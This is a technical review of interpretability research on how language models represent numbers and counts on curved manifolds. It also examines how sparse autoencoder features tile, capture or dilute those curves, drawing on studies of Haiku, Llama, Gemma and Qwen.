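A linear map can move a curve by a fixed amount, but to add two numbers, a model must move one by an amount that depends on the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B do this with a generalised helix, which has one straight direction and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On their "clock" account, the model adds the two numbers' angles on each circle, as if turning a clock hand. In a causal test on GPT-J, replacing a number's activation with the fitted point on the helix raised the score of the right answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activation and 6.1 for an equal number of principal components. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then appear to build the helix for the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that these MLPs use identities such as $\cos(a+b) =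 \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$, but could not isolate this step. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models.

Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle but adds them as ordinary numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that, to get the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using circles with base-10 periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and only then converts the result to February. In principle, it could instead turn the circle of months halfway. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered with the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 percent of cases, and never with a month. Removing 28 neurons in layer 18 reduced its accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, and the neurons that matter for months are among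 these 28. On the last token of the question, where the addition takes place, the circle of months can't be reliably detected until layers 22 to 25. The paper did not study how the later layers turn 14 into February.

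## How dictionary features tile a curve

A dictionary feature adds a non-negative multiple of one fixed direction to the reconstruction, which suits a concept that varies only in strength. In Haiku's residual stream, character counts of 42 and 100 point in different directions, so no single feature can reconstruct both. An autoencoder trained on such a curve has to use several features for one quantity. Researchers found ten for Haiku's character count. It is less clear whether a larger dictionary would use more.

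### Features on a circle

The simplest example is a circle of radius 1. Suppose that $n$ features have evenly spaced directions and that only one may be active at a time. The best reconstruction of a point is then its projection onto the nearest direction. A point halfway between two directions is at an angle of $\pi/n$ from both, so the worst squared error is

$$\sin^2(\pi/n).$$

Dictionary features *tile* a circle when each feature is active on its own short arc and the arcs together cover the circle. The reconstruction error is 0.095 with ten features, 0.024 with 20 and 0.006 with 40. Adding features always reduces the error, but each doubling removes only about a quarter as much as the one before.

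If two features may be active at once, four are enough: one along the positive and one along the negative direction of each axis. For an angle $\theta$ between 0° and 90°, for example,

$$(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta) = \cos\theta\,(1,0) + \sin\theta\,(0,1),$$

and the other three quarters work the same way. One small, fixed group of features now rebuilds every point exactly, which is *capture*. A fifth feature can't reduce the error because there is none left. The choice between tiling and capture therefore depends on how many features may be active at once.

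Many autoencoders have no fixed limit and instead penalise the sum of the activations, which favours tiling again. With the four axis features, this sum averages $4/\pi \approx 1.27$. With $n$ features, of which only the two nearest to the point are active, it averages

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n},$$

which approaches 1 as $n$ grows. Narrower tiles therefore lower the penalty even when the reconstruction is already perfect.

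| Features | Worst squared error, one active | Average sum of activations, two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | 1.273 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 1.034 |
| 20 | 0.024 | 1.008 |
| 40 | 0.006 | 1.002 |

The last column assumes ideal activations. An encoder that applies a linear function and a ReLU can produce them exactly for the four axis features, but only approximately for narrower tiles.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders with this kind of penalty on points from a circle. As the number of features increased from 4 to 8 to 24, the arcs became narrower and the total loss fell slightly. The loss levelled off only after dozens of features had been added.

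Real activations contain many quantities at once, which complicates the choice. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, built artificial activations in 128 dimensions by adding points from a few of 48 shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices. They trained autoencoders with 512 features that keep only the $k$ largest activations. The autoencoders captured the shapes best with $k$ near 4. With a smaller $k$, unrelated shapes had to share features and each shape broke into pieces. With a larger $k$, many redundant features were active at every point. They also report this *dilution* in autoencoders trained on Llama-3.1-8B.

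### The ten count features

The tuning curves of Haiku's ten count features look like a row of overlapping hills that get wider at higher counts. One feature fades out as the next fades in, so two or three neighbours are active at a time.

Because the activations of neighbouring features rise and fall roughly like sine waves, Gurnee and colleagues expected the reconstruction to follow a curve from one feature's direction to the next. It did, with slight kinks near the feature directions. They compare the rebuilt curve to a spline, which is made of short, simple pieces joined end to end.

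When two features are active, the reconstruction lies in the plane that contains their directions. On a circle, all pairs of neighbouring features span the same plane. Haiku's curve winds through six dimensions, so each pair spans a different plane, and the reconstruction kinks where it passes a feature's direction and turns from one plane into the next. A third active feature can smooth the kink.

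On a circle, capture and tiling are hard to tell apart from tuning curves, because each of the four axis features is also active over a limited stretch. The difference is clearer in six dimensions. Capture would use 12 features, a plus and a minus for each axis, with up to six active at once. Several would have tuning curves with more than one hill, because a rippled curve goes back and forth along some of its axes. Haiku's features have one hill each, and only two or three are active at once, so they tile the curve. They don't use more features than capture would, and the advantage of tiling here is that fewer are active at any one token. However, the researchers looked for features with smooth tuning curves, which may have favoured those with a single hill.

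The widening may occur because high counts lie closer together on the curve than low ones, so a tile of the same length covers more of them. Low counts are also more common, so training gains more from representing them precisely.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to *place cells*, mammalian neurons that are active when the animal is in a particular place, and to *curve detectors* in vision models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) discusses curve detectors as a puzzle. Earlier researchers had found about ten neurons that each respond to a limited range of orientations, although a network could represent the orientation of a curved line with just two, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine. To find out why, Chris Olah and Josh Batson trained a toy network on features arranged around a circle and varied how finely it had to tell positions apart. They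 report an "emergent discretization", in which the network represents a continuous range with discrete units, and suggest that this may be what people mean by features. They call the results "extremely preliminary" and warn that the network may have discretised the finest scale only because its training failed to find a better solution.

Place cells and curve detectors are parts of the brain or network under study, but the count features come from a separate network trained with a sparsity penalty. As the circle shows, such a penalty can produce tiles from data that has no divisions. The ten features are therefore poor evidence that Haiku itself divides the count into ten ranges. The position neurons that Voita and colleagues found in OPT are more like place cells, because they are part of the model.

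### When common curves use up the dictionary

If more tiles always reduce the loss a little, a larger dictionary might keep adding features to a common curve instead of finding rare concepts. Michaud and colleagues worked out when this would happen. In their model, concept $i$ is present in a share $p_i$ of the activations, and $n_i$ of the dictionary's $N$ features represent it. They assume that each feature serves only one concept and that different concepts lie in perpendicular subspaces. The losses then simply add up:

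$$\mathcal L = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss on concept $i$ when it is present. Real features break both assumptions, as the researchers acknowledge.

The simplest concepts are either present or absent and need one direction. The loss for such a concept is 1 without a feature and only the small sparsity penalty with one. A second feature doesn't reduce it further, so the best dictionary has one feature for each of the $N$ most common concepts. If frequencies fall off as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $i$ is now the concept's rank, the loss that a larger dictionary could still remove falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

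For a manifold, the loss may keep falling with every added feature. Suppose that it falls as $L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$ for every concept. In the best allocation, one more feature must bring the same gain wherever it goes, so $p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ has to be equal for all concepts. This gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the gains from tiling run out quickly, and the number of concepts found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the most common concepts keep a fixed share of the dictionary however large it gets. The number of concepts found then grows only as

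$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7. A dictionary with ten times as many features would cover only five times as many concepts, and about a third of its features would represent the most common concept.

A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's features. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with $\alpha = 0.5$ in which the most common concept was a manifold with a small $\beta$ and all the others were simple directions. Of the dictionary's 100 million features, about 97 million went to the manifold, and the dictionary represented only 3 million concepts.

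### Which shapes attract too many features

The severity of this problem depends on $\beta$, which depends on the shape of the manifold. On a circle with one active feature, the error falls roughly as $n^{-2}$, so $\beta$ is about 2, and the circle would not use up the dictionary for any plausible $\alpha$. Manifolds with more intrinsic dimensions need many more tiles for the same precision, so adding tiles reduces the error more slowly but remains useful for longer.

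Michaud and colleagues measured this on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre. For spheres in six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was only about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 features, and the loss was still falling at the end.

When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped improving at about $2d$ features for a shape in $d$ dimensions, probably one positive and one negative feature for each axis. This happened with both an ordinary ReLU and JumpReLU, a variant that sets every value below a learned threshold to zero.

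A likely reason is that an encoder can't easily pick out an angle when vector lengths vary. On a circle of radius 1, a feature that should be active within 30° of its direction needs a threshold of $\cos 30° \approx 0.87$. At radius 2, the same threshold makes the feature active within 64°, and at radius 0.5 it is never active. The axis features have a threshold of zero, so they are active over the same range of angles at every radius.

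The researchers think varying lengths are more realistic, and they say this result is probably the strongest argument against the danger they describe. The result may apply to Haiku, where the length of the count vector seems to indicate how confident the estimate is. But they also say autoencoders could behave differently on a manifold that ripples through many dimensions, and the count curve ripples through six.

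### Evidence from real autoencoders

To estimate $\alpha$, Michaud and colleagues ranked the features of two sparse autoencoders by how often they are active. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. Frequency falls with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57. From this they infer an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a slip, because the exponent in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be negative and the dictionaries safe. They also warn that tiling distorts these frequencies. They make a second estimate from the rate at which language models improve with size and get 0.07 or 0.34, but they call it highly speculative.

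The researchers also looked for the tiles directly. Many features on one low-dimensional manifold would have nearly parallel directions, so each should have a cosine similarity close to 1 with its nearest neighbour. In the Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, only a small share of features came close to this. Some autoencoders had between 10 and 100 features with a similarity above 0.97. In the one they examined more closely, the nearest neighbour of each such feature was never active in 250 million tokens, so the pairs weren't tiling anything. Many of the features that were still active responded to single digits or letters. The researchers wonder whether the autoencoder had started to tile some manifold there earlier in training.

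This test can detect only very fine tiling. On a circle, neighbouring features exceed a similarity of 0.97 only when there are at least 26 of them. With ten, the similarity is 0.81, so the test would have missed tiles like Haiku's. In the vision model Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of features did have a nearly parallel neighbour, but these could be duplicates, which the penalty used there does little to discourage. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders over-tile.

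Later work on the same collection gives a further, indirect hint. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) used 844 autoencoders to measure how quickly reconstruction error falls with dictionary size in all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The curvature of a layer's activations was the best single predictor of this rate. In the larger model, it accounted for 87 percent of the variation between layers when they predicted each layer's rate from the other layers. They also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial manifolds, where intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell and curvature mainly determined the error left at the largest dictionary size.

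In the allocation model, the total loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ when tiling is harmless and as $N^{-\beta}$ when common manifolds use up the dictionary. Only $\beta$ depends on geometry, so a rate that follows the geometry would be evidence for the harmful case, but only weak evidence, because the frequencies of concepts may also change from layer to layer. Zaher and colleagues describe the shape of all of a layer's activations together and don't count how many features each manifold receives.

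### Similar tiles at different sizes

To address this concern, Gurnee and colleagues compared the count features from three dictionaries of different sizes. They found very similar tuning curves, including the gradual widening. The similarities between the feature directions were also fairly consistent and showed the same ringing. They call this set of tiles "in some sense *canonical*" and conclude that the count curve doesn't keep gaining features as dictionaries grow.

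A rough calculation supports them. In the allocation model with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$ (the $\beta$ for a circle with one active feature), the most common curve in a dictionary of ten million features would receive more than 2,000 features, and the hundredth most common about 220. A curve would have to rank around 50,000th to receive only ten. The count is present at almost every token of wrapped text, so such a low rank seems unlikely. The loss on the count curve probably levels off early, as it did for the shapes with varying lengths.

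On the other hand, ten may be too low. The researchers looked for features with strong, smooth tuning curves, so they might have missed narrow or rarely active features on the same curve. A larger dictionary might contain more such features.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tiles are so similar because the start of the line anchors them. On a closed circle, turning all the feature directions by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged, so two training runs could easily end with different tiles. A line of text, however, has a fixed beginning, and if the first tile has to start there, the positions of the others may follow from their widths. This could explain where the tiles lie, but not why their number stays the same. A comparison with a closed cycle, such as the months, would test the idea, because its tiles should shift from one run to the next.

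Such shifts are one way Bhalla and colleagues explain why autoencoders trained twice on the same activations often learn different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues studied this across many models and autoencoders in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). Features that didn't recur had little individual effect, but they were concentrated in low-dimensional subspaces that did recur. The recurring features accounted for most of the reconstruction. Haiku's count features could well belong to this stable group, though comparing dictionary sizes doesn't show how much they depend on random initialization.

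### Splitting by line width

Even within one dictionary, several features in Haiku can cover the same part of the curve. The three features for counts of about 20 to 45 differ in how they depend on the line width, an example of what Gurnee and colleagues call feature splitting.

These features divide the range of counts according to a second quantity, width, whereas over-tiling a curve would cut that range into finer pieces. Count and width together form a surface, which has room for many more tiles than a curve. Ten ranges of count combined with ten ranges of width would give 100 tiles. A dictionary could therefore keep adding features that would look like copies of the same ten hills when plotted against count alone. Three features are too few to tell whether this happens.

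A direct test would be to train dictionaries of many sizes, several times each, and count every active feature whose direction lies mainly in the count subspace, whatever its tuning curve. If the number stays near ten, the conclusion from Haiku holds. If it keeps growing with the dictionary, features that could have represented rarer concepts are representing the count curve instead. It would also help to check whether the larger dictionaries find rare concepts of known frequency at the expected rate, since missing those concepts is the practical harm.

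Gemma Scope already allows a small version of this test, because it has autoencoders with roughly 16,000, 128,000 and one million features for layer 9 of Gemma-2-9B. T-Tech found count features in layer 11 of the same model. The amount of training also varied with dictionary size, which complicates the comparison. Zaher and colleagues point out the same problem in their own measurements.

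## Whether the tiled description is faithful or fragmented

A description of a model in terms of dictionary features can be faithful in four senses: the features rebuild the activations accurately, intervening on them changes the model's behaviour as the description predicts, the same features return when researchers retrain the dictionary, and the description is about as simple as the mechanism. A description can be faithful in one sense and not in another. For example, 40 narrow tiles on a circle rebuild every point almost perfectly, but a list of 40 features doesn't show that they form a circle, and a second training run could put all of them at different angles.

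### Two descriptions of one curve

Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve in Haiku as two descriptions of the same object. A boundary head, for example, can be described as a table of weights, one for each pair of a count feature and a width feature, or as sliding one curve along another. They consider both descriptions true, apart from reconstruction error, but say that the features break the model into so many pieces that the computation looks needlessly complicated. They call this the *complexity tax*.

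A circle shows how large the tax can be. Suppose that ten count features and ten width features lie at the same evenly spaced angles, 36° apart, and that the head rotates the count by an angle $\alpha$. The table entry for count feature $m$ and width feature $n$ is then

$$d_m W_{QK}\, d_n^{\mathsf T} = \cos\big(36°(m-n) + \alpha\big).$$

The table has 100 entries but at most ten different values, all determined by the angle $\alpha$. Three such heads can be described with either 300 entries or three angles. In Haiku the reduction would be smaller, because the tiles widen at higher counts and the curve winds through six dimensions.

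The ten features reconstruct the curve of averages well, but this doesn't show how large the error is at individual tokens. There is less evidence about the effects of changing the features. The ablation and replacement experiments on Haiku changed the six-dimensional subspace, not individual features, so they are only indirect evidence for the features.

Changing one feature at a time would probably work badly. If an activation is at $(1, 0)$ on a circle of radius 1, switching on the feature at 90° with a strength of 1 moves it to $(1, 1)$, which is only halfway to the intended angle and 41 percent too long. Switching on the feature at 180° instead moves it to $(0, 0)$, where it no longer represents any value. Reaching the intended point requires switching off the old features at the same time.

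Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering a model with individual features is often weak or brittle. They steered Llama-3.1-8B along curves instead. In one example, they averaged the activations within temperature bins and moved an activation in small steps from one average to the next. The model's probabilities for words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly along the way. This shows that the path between averages affects behaviour, but it is again evidence for the curve, not for the features that tile it.

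Gurnee and colleagues' early failure with probing alone is a strong reason to use features for discovery, but features that help researchers find a mechanism may not be the best description of it. The geometric description also had drawbacks, since it took a lot of researcher time and required a variable with known values. Gurnee and colleagues call their success an existence proof more than a general recipe.

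### Capture, shattering and dilution

To say precisely when a dictionary keeps a manifold in one piece, Bhalla and colleagues start from a simple model of activations. Each activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds,

$$x = \sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i),$$

where $S$ is the small set of manifolds present, $m_i$ is a position on manifold $i$, and $f_i$ places that position in activation space. If every manifold is a straight ray, this is the usual picture of one direction per concept. They don't claim that real networks satisfy the model exactly.

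An autoencoder *captures* a manifold $\mathcal M$ with precision $\varepsilon$ if there is one fixed group of features $S^*$, no larger than the manifold's embedding dimension, such that

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i\in S^*} z_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } x \text{ on } \mathcal M.$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. The same few features have to work everywhere on the manifold.

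This limit can exclude sets of features that do what capture is meant to do. A circle has an embedding dimension of 2, but an ordinary autoencoder can only add its features in positive amounts, so two features reach only the sector between their directions. Unless a constant offset moves the circle into that sector, the autoencoder needs more features than the limit allows, such as the four axis features in the earlier example.

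An autoencoder that doesn't capture a manifold may tile it in one of two ways. In *shattering*, different parts of the manifold activate almost entirely different features, so activity passes from one feature to the next along the curve. In *dilution*, each part activates several features, many of them shared with neighbouring parts, and no group of features within the limit accounts for the whole manifold. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the more serious problem because the features then follow no clear pattern that a researcher could use to reconstruct the manifold.

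They also prove a theorem about when capture is possible. It has three conditions for a manifold with an embedding dimension of $k$:

- The dictionary contains $k$ features whose directions span exactly the flat space around the manifold.
- No two features in the dictionary are too similar. The largest cosine similarity between any two, ignoring its sign, has to be below $1/(2k-1)$.
- The autoencoder already reconstructs points on the manifold with a small error.

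An idealised procedure then captures the manifold by picking features from this dictionary one at a time, with an error proportional to the autoencoder's.

For a circle, the similarity between any two features has to stay below 0.33 in absolute value. For a curve in six dimensions, like Haiku's character count, the limit is 0.09, so any two features would have to be at least 85° apart. Neighbouring tiles are far too similar to meet these limits. With ten tiles around a circle, neighbours have a similarity of 0.81. Opposite axis features also fail, because their similarity is −1.

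The theorem also can't predict whether training will find the right group of features, because its first condition assumes that the group already exists. And because the idealised procedure may subtract features as well as add them, a trained encoder could still fail with the same dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the idealised procedure and a trained encoder.

### A test with known shapes

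Their artificial benchmark of 48 shapes allows a direct check, because the correct contribution of each shape is known. It has eight kinds of shape in six variants each, from line segments and circles to Möbius strips and Swiss rolls. To score an autoencoder on one shape, the researchers pick $n$ features one by one, each time taking the direction that explains most of what remains of the shape. They then keep only the activations of those features and compute

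$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert m - \hat m^{(n)}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert m - \bar m\rVert^2},$$

where $m$ is the shape's true contribution, $\hat m^{(n)}$ is the reconstruction from the $n$ features, and $\bar m$ is the average contribution. A value near 1 when $n$ equals the embedding dimension means capture.

This score was highest when the autoencoder kept about four features active. That is surprising because every test activation contains four shapes with an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so representing all four positions exactly takes ten or eleven coordinates. Four active features leave only one per shape, and one feature can't give both coordinates of a point on a circle. The score may peak there because the reconstruction of each shape is concentrated in few features, even if it is incomplete.

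A second result in the same benchmark fits the count of coordinates better. When the researchers grouped features that were active together, the groups matched the true shapes most clearly with roughly 8 to 16 active features. Both results show a best level of sparsity, but that level differs between them.

### Five kinds of autoencoder on Llama

On real activations, Bhalla and colleagues found no compact capture. They trained autoencoders on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and the five types differ in how they enforce sparsity:

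| Type | How it limits active features |
|---|---|
| Standard | Penalises the sum of the activations |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each feature |
| TopK | Keeps a fixed number of features per token |
| BatchTopK | Keeps a fixed average number over many tokens |
| Matryoshka | Like BatchTopK, but smaller nested groups must also reconstruct the activation |

The main analysis used only the autoencoders that explained more than 85 percent of the variance, which were 16 of the 25 according to the figures in the appendix. Even these can leave up to 15 percent of the overall variance unexplained.

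The researchers tested nine quantities: colour, temperature, age, location, day of the week, year, formality, sentence length and political bias. Reconstruction of the manifolds kept improving as they added features, and levelled off only when the number of features was well above the embedding dimension. This is an average over manifolds and autoencoder types, so some cases may be much closer to capture than others. The need for separate positive and negative features could account for up to a factor of two in the number of features. The researchers attribute the rest of the excess to dilution.

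The tuning curves for years show that extra features aren't always redundant. Most of the autoencoders had features for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and features for particular decades. Ten digit features and 20 decade features can distinguish 200 years, which would otherwise take 200 detectors. If the curve for years is a helix that turns once a decade, the digit features give the position around the turn and the decade features give the position along the axis. A method that looks for a single row of neighbouring tiles would miss this arrangement.

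Bhalla and colleagues also found that the feature directions of different autoencoders agreed poorly, even when the features were matched as closely as possible. The matched features' activations agreed only slightly better on random text, but they agreed strongly on inputs from a single manifold. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features lie in reproducible subspaces, and it suggests that the geometry recurs even where the individual features don't. Part of the disagreement, though, must come from the autoencoders' different architectures rather than from chance in training.

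### Grouping features by co-activation

If a manifold is spread over many features, researchers need a way to find the ones that belong together. Comparing directions is the obvious method, but features at opposite ends of a curve may point in unrelated directions, and features that capture a manifold may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked at when features are active. They recorded each feature as $s_i = 1$ if active and $s_i = -1$ if not, and fitted an *Ising model*, which physicists use for interacting magnets:

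$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active. After adjusting for the other features, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Without this adjustment, two features could seem coupled just because both tend to occur with a third. Strong couplings of either sign suggest that two features belong to the same manifold.

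The researchers compared five measures on three features each for colours, days and temperatures. Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, but similarity between directions did not. A much simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, worked about as well as the Ising couplings. With only nine features, the comparison can't show whether the Ising model is worth its extra complexity.

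On a full BatchTopK dictionary for Llama, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. This is encouraging because a researcher who starts from known variables would be unlikely to think of it.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, objects that a zero coupling proves two features are independent, given the others, only if every combination of active and inactive features has some chance of occurring. A TopK autoencoder rules out nearly all combinations by fixing the number of active features. Switching one feature on then forces another off, which can produce couplings unrelated to a manifold. The objection applies directly to the artificial benchmark, which used TopK. It applies less to the Llama dictionary,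 which used BatchTopK, because that method lets the number of active features vary from token to token.

Bhalla and colleagues themselves call the method unreliable and describe it as a workaround until someone develops dictionaries that treat geometric objects as their basic units. Many features respond to more than one thing, which blurs the pattern of co-activation, and the groups can be no better than the underlying tiling.

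### Do stable tiles contradict dilution?

Haiku's ten count features look orderly, while the features in Llama look redundant and unstable. The two studies differ in almost every respect, however:

| | Haiku study | Llama study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Layers | 1 and 2 | 19 |
| Dictionary | Crosscoder with 10 million features | Autoencoders with 32,768 or 65,536 features |
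| Quantity | Character count | Nine others, including sentence length |
| Tokens | All tokens of wrapped text | Last token of each text |
| Choice of features | Strong, smooth tuning curves | Most variance explained |
| Dictionaries compared | Different sizes | Different types and settings |

Bhalla and colleagues did not test character count. The closest quantity they tested is sentence length, but it describes a whole sentence, and a model doesn't need to update it at every token to decide where a line ends.

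How the features were chosen may explain much of the difference. Searching for smooth tuning curves favours clean tiles, while adding features by the variance they explain also includes mixed ones. Applying either method to the other model might make the contrast less striking.

Haiku's features would probably fail the strict test for capture too. A reconstruction from only six of the ten features, one for each dimension, would have gaps and would keep improving until all ten were included. But ten features for six dimensions are hardly redundant.

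Bhalla and colleagues also measure the regimes by averaging the signs of the couplings within a group $G$ of features:

$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}} \sum_{a<b} \operatorname{sign}(J_{ab})$$

A value of $\rho$ near 1 in a small group means capture. In a large group, a value near −1 means shattering and one near 0 means dilution. A rough estimate for Haiku assumes that each count feature has positive couplings only with its immediate neighbours and negative ones with the rest. Nine of the 45 pairs are positive, so $\rho = -0.6$. If couplings with the next-nearest neighbours are also positive, the number of positive pairs rises to 17 and $\rho = -0.24$. On these assumptions, Haiku's count lies between shattering and dilution, but the group is too small to fit either definition well.

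The two studies don't contradict each other, because the stable tiles are evidence about a single quantity that matters at almost every token of wrapped text, while dilution was found in the average of nine other quantities. The best available place to compare the findings is layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, where T-Tech found count features whose directions together nearly contain the counting curve. Running the restricted reconstruction there, on several dictionaries trained from different random seeds, would show whether character count is an exception to dilution.

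### Dictionaries built for curved objects

One alternative is to use typical activations as landmarks and reconstruct each activation as a weighted average of a few nearby ones. This works for a single curve but not for a sum of several. One landmark might stand for a count of 42 in a chemistry text and another for a count of 42 in a court ruling, with no landmark for the count alone. Bhalla and colleagues prove that when the manifolds lie in perpendicular subspaces, the landmarks can't lie close to a single manifold if the others always contribute something. SpaDE, a dictionary of this kind, explained only about 62 percent of the variance on Llama.

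*Block-sparse* dictionaries still use directions but switch them on and off in groups. A group of two directions, with positive or negative coefficients $a$ and $b$, can rebuild every point on a circle. A common penalty for such a group is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, which equals 1 everywhere on a circle of radius 1. Unlike the ordinary penalty, it does not push training toward narrow tiles. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies block-sparse dictionaries to concept manifolds in vision models.

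*Bilinear autoencoders* replace each feature's direction with a small subspace. The activation of an ordinary feature depends on one inner product, whereas a bilinear one computes

$$z_i = x^{\mathsf T} W_i\, x = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_j\cdot x)^2,$$

where the $v_j$ are perpendicular directions and the $\lambda_j$ are their weights. With two directions and equal weights, $z_i$ is proportional to the squared length of the activation's projection onto a plane. It is the same all the way round a circle centred on the origin, so the feature shows that the circle is present but not which point on it. To find the point, a researcher projects the activation onto the directions $v_j$, which come directly from the autoencoder's weights.

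Bilinear autoencoders reconstruct $xx^{\mathsf T}$, the products of all pairs of coordinates of $x$, instead of $x$ itself. These products are the same for $x$ and $-x$. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) present the method as a direct answer to the tiling problem and say that one bilinear feature with $r$ directions can capture any manifold in $r$ dimensions.

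A single bilinear feature can identify the subspace that contains the curve, but it can't fully reconstruct $xx^{\mathsf T}$ because it contains no information about the position on the curve. With equal weights, it rebuilds only $1/r$ of the squared size of $xx^{\mathsf T}$, where $r$ is the dimension of the subspace. This is half for a circle and one sixth for a curve in six dimensions. Other features have to supply the rest, bringing the total to as many as 3 for a circle and 21 for six dimensions. Representing the position therefore takes either several features or a separate projection.

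The researchers tested three versions on the even layers of the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. In the first, each feature has one direction. In the second, a feature can combine a few directions, which are chosen during training. The third has no such restriction. Reconstruction error was consistently lowest for the third version and highest for the first. This suggests that single squared directions miss some structure, although a more flexible method should reconstruct better anyway.

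In layer 18, five dimensions described most of the second version's features well. Much of the structure was one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated shapes. One feature placed uses of "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol, and another separated uses of "in" by whether a time or a place followed. The unrestricted features gave a better reconstruction but used so many dimensions that they were hard to interpret.

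Dictionaries with curved objects built in have stability results similar to those of ordinary dictionaries, and their individual parts don't seem to be canonical. Dooms and colleagues compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. Individual features agreed by 15 to 50 percent, while the overall subspace agreed by more than 90 percent when the penalties were similar. An earlier version in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) reached over 99 percent agreement between random starting points, but that figure is also for the reconstruction as a whole.

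Neither bilinear study tested whether changing the features alters the model's behaviour, and both leave this to future work. The counting curves in Haiku and Llama would be good test cases because the correct subspace is already known and removing it measurably affects newlines. A successful method should find this subspace as one feature or one small group of features, without the labels that Gurnee and colleagues needed.

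### What single directions still offer

Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 groups of features in layer 18 of a small Qwen3 model, chosen as likely to have structure in several dimensions. Most of the concepts still looked linear, with one or a few directions standing out, though roughly half also had some nonlinear structure. For the linear concepts, a single direction may be a simpler description than a curve.

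Ordinary features also cover parts of a computation for which nobody has found a curve. The newline decision for the aluminum prompt depends on a prediction of the next word, and the possible words have no numerical order like that of character counts from 1 to 150. Gurnee and colleagues relied entirely on features to explain this prediction. With only the known manifolds, they could have explained how the model measures the line but not how it predicts "aluminum".

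A manifold's geometry can still be recovered from a tiled description. For days and colours, Bhalla and colleagues took three features per manifold and projected the activations onto the space spanned by their directions. This recovered the continuous shape better than using the features' activations as coordinates. The features therefore identified the right subspace even where their activations represented the shape poorly, so a researcher can use them to find a manifold without treating each one as a separate concept.

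Haiku's features are more faithful than the curve in one respect. The curve averages over all line widths, so it loses the differences between the three features that cover the same range of counts but depend differently on line width. Someone who used only the curve would have to know to add line width as a second coordinate.
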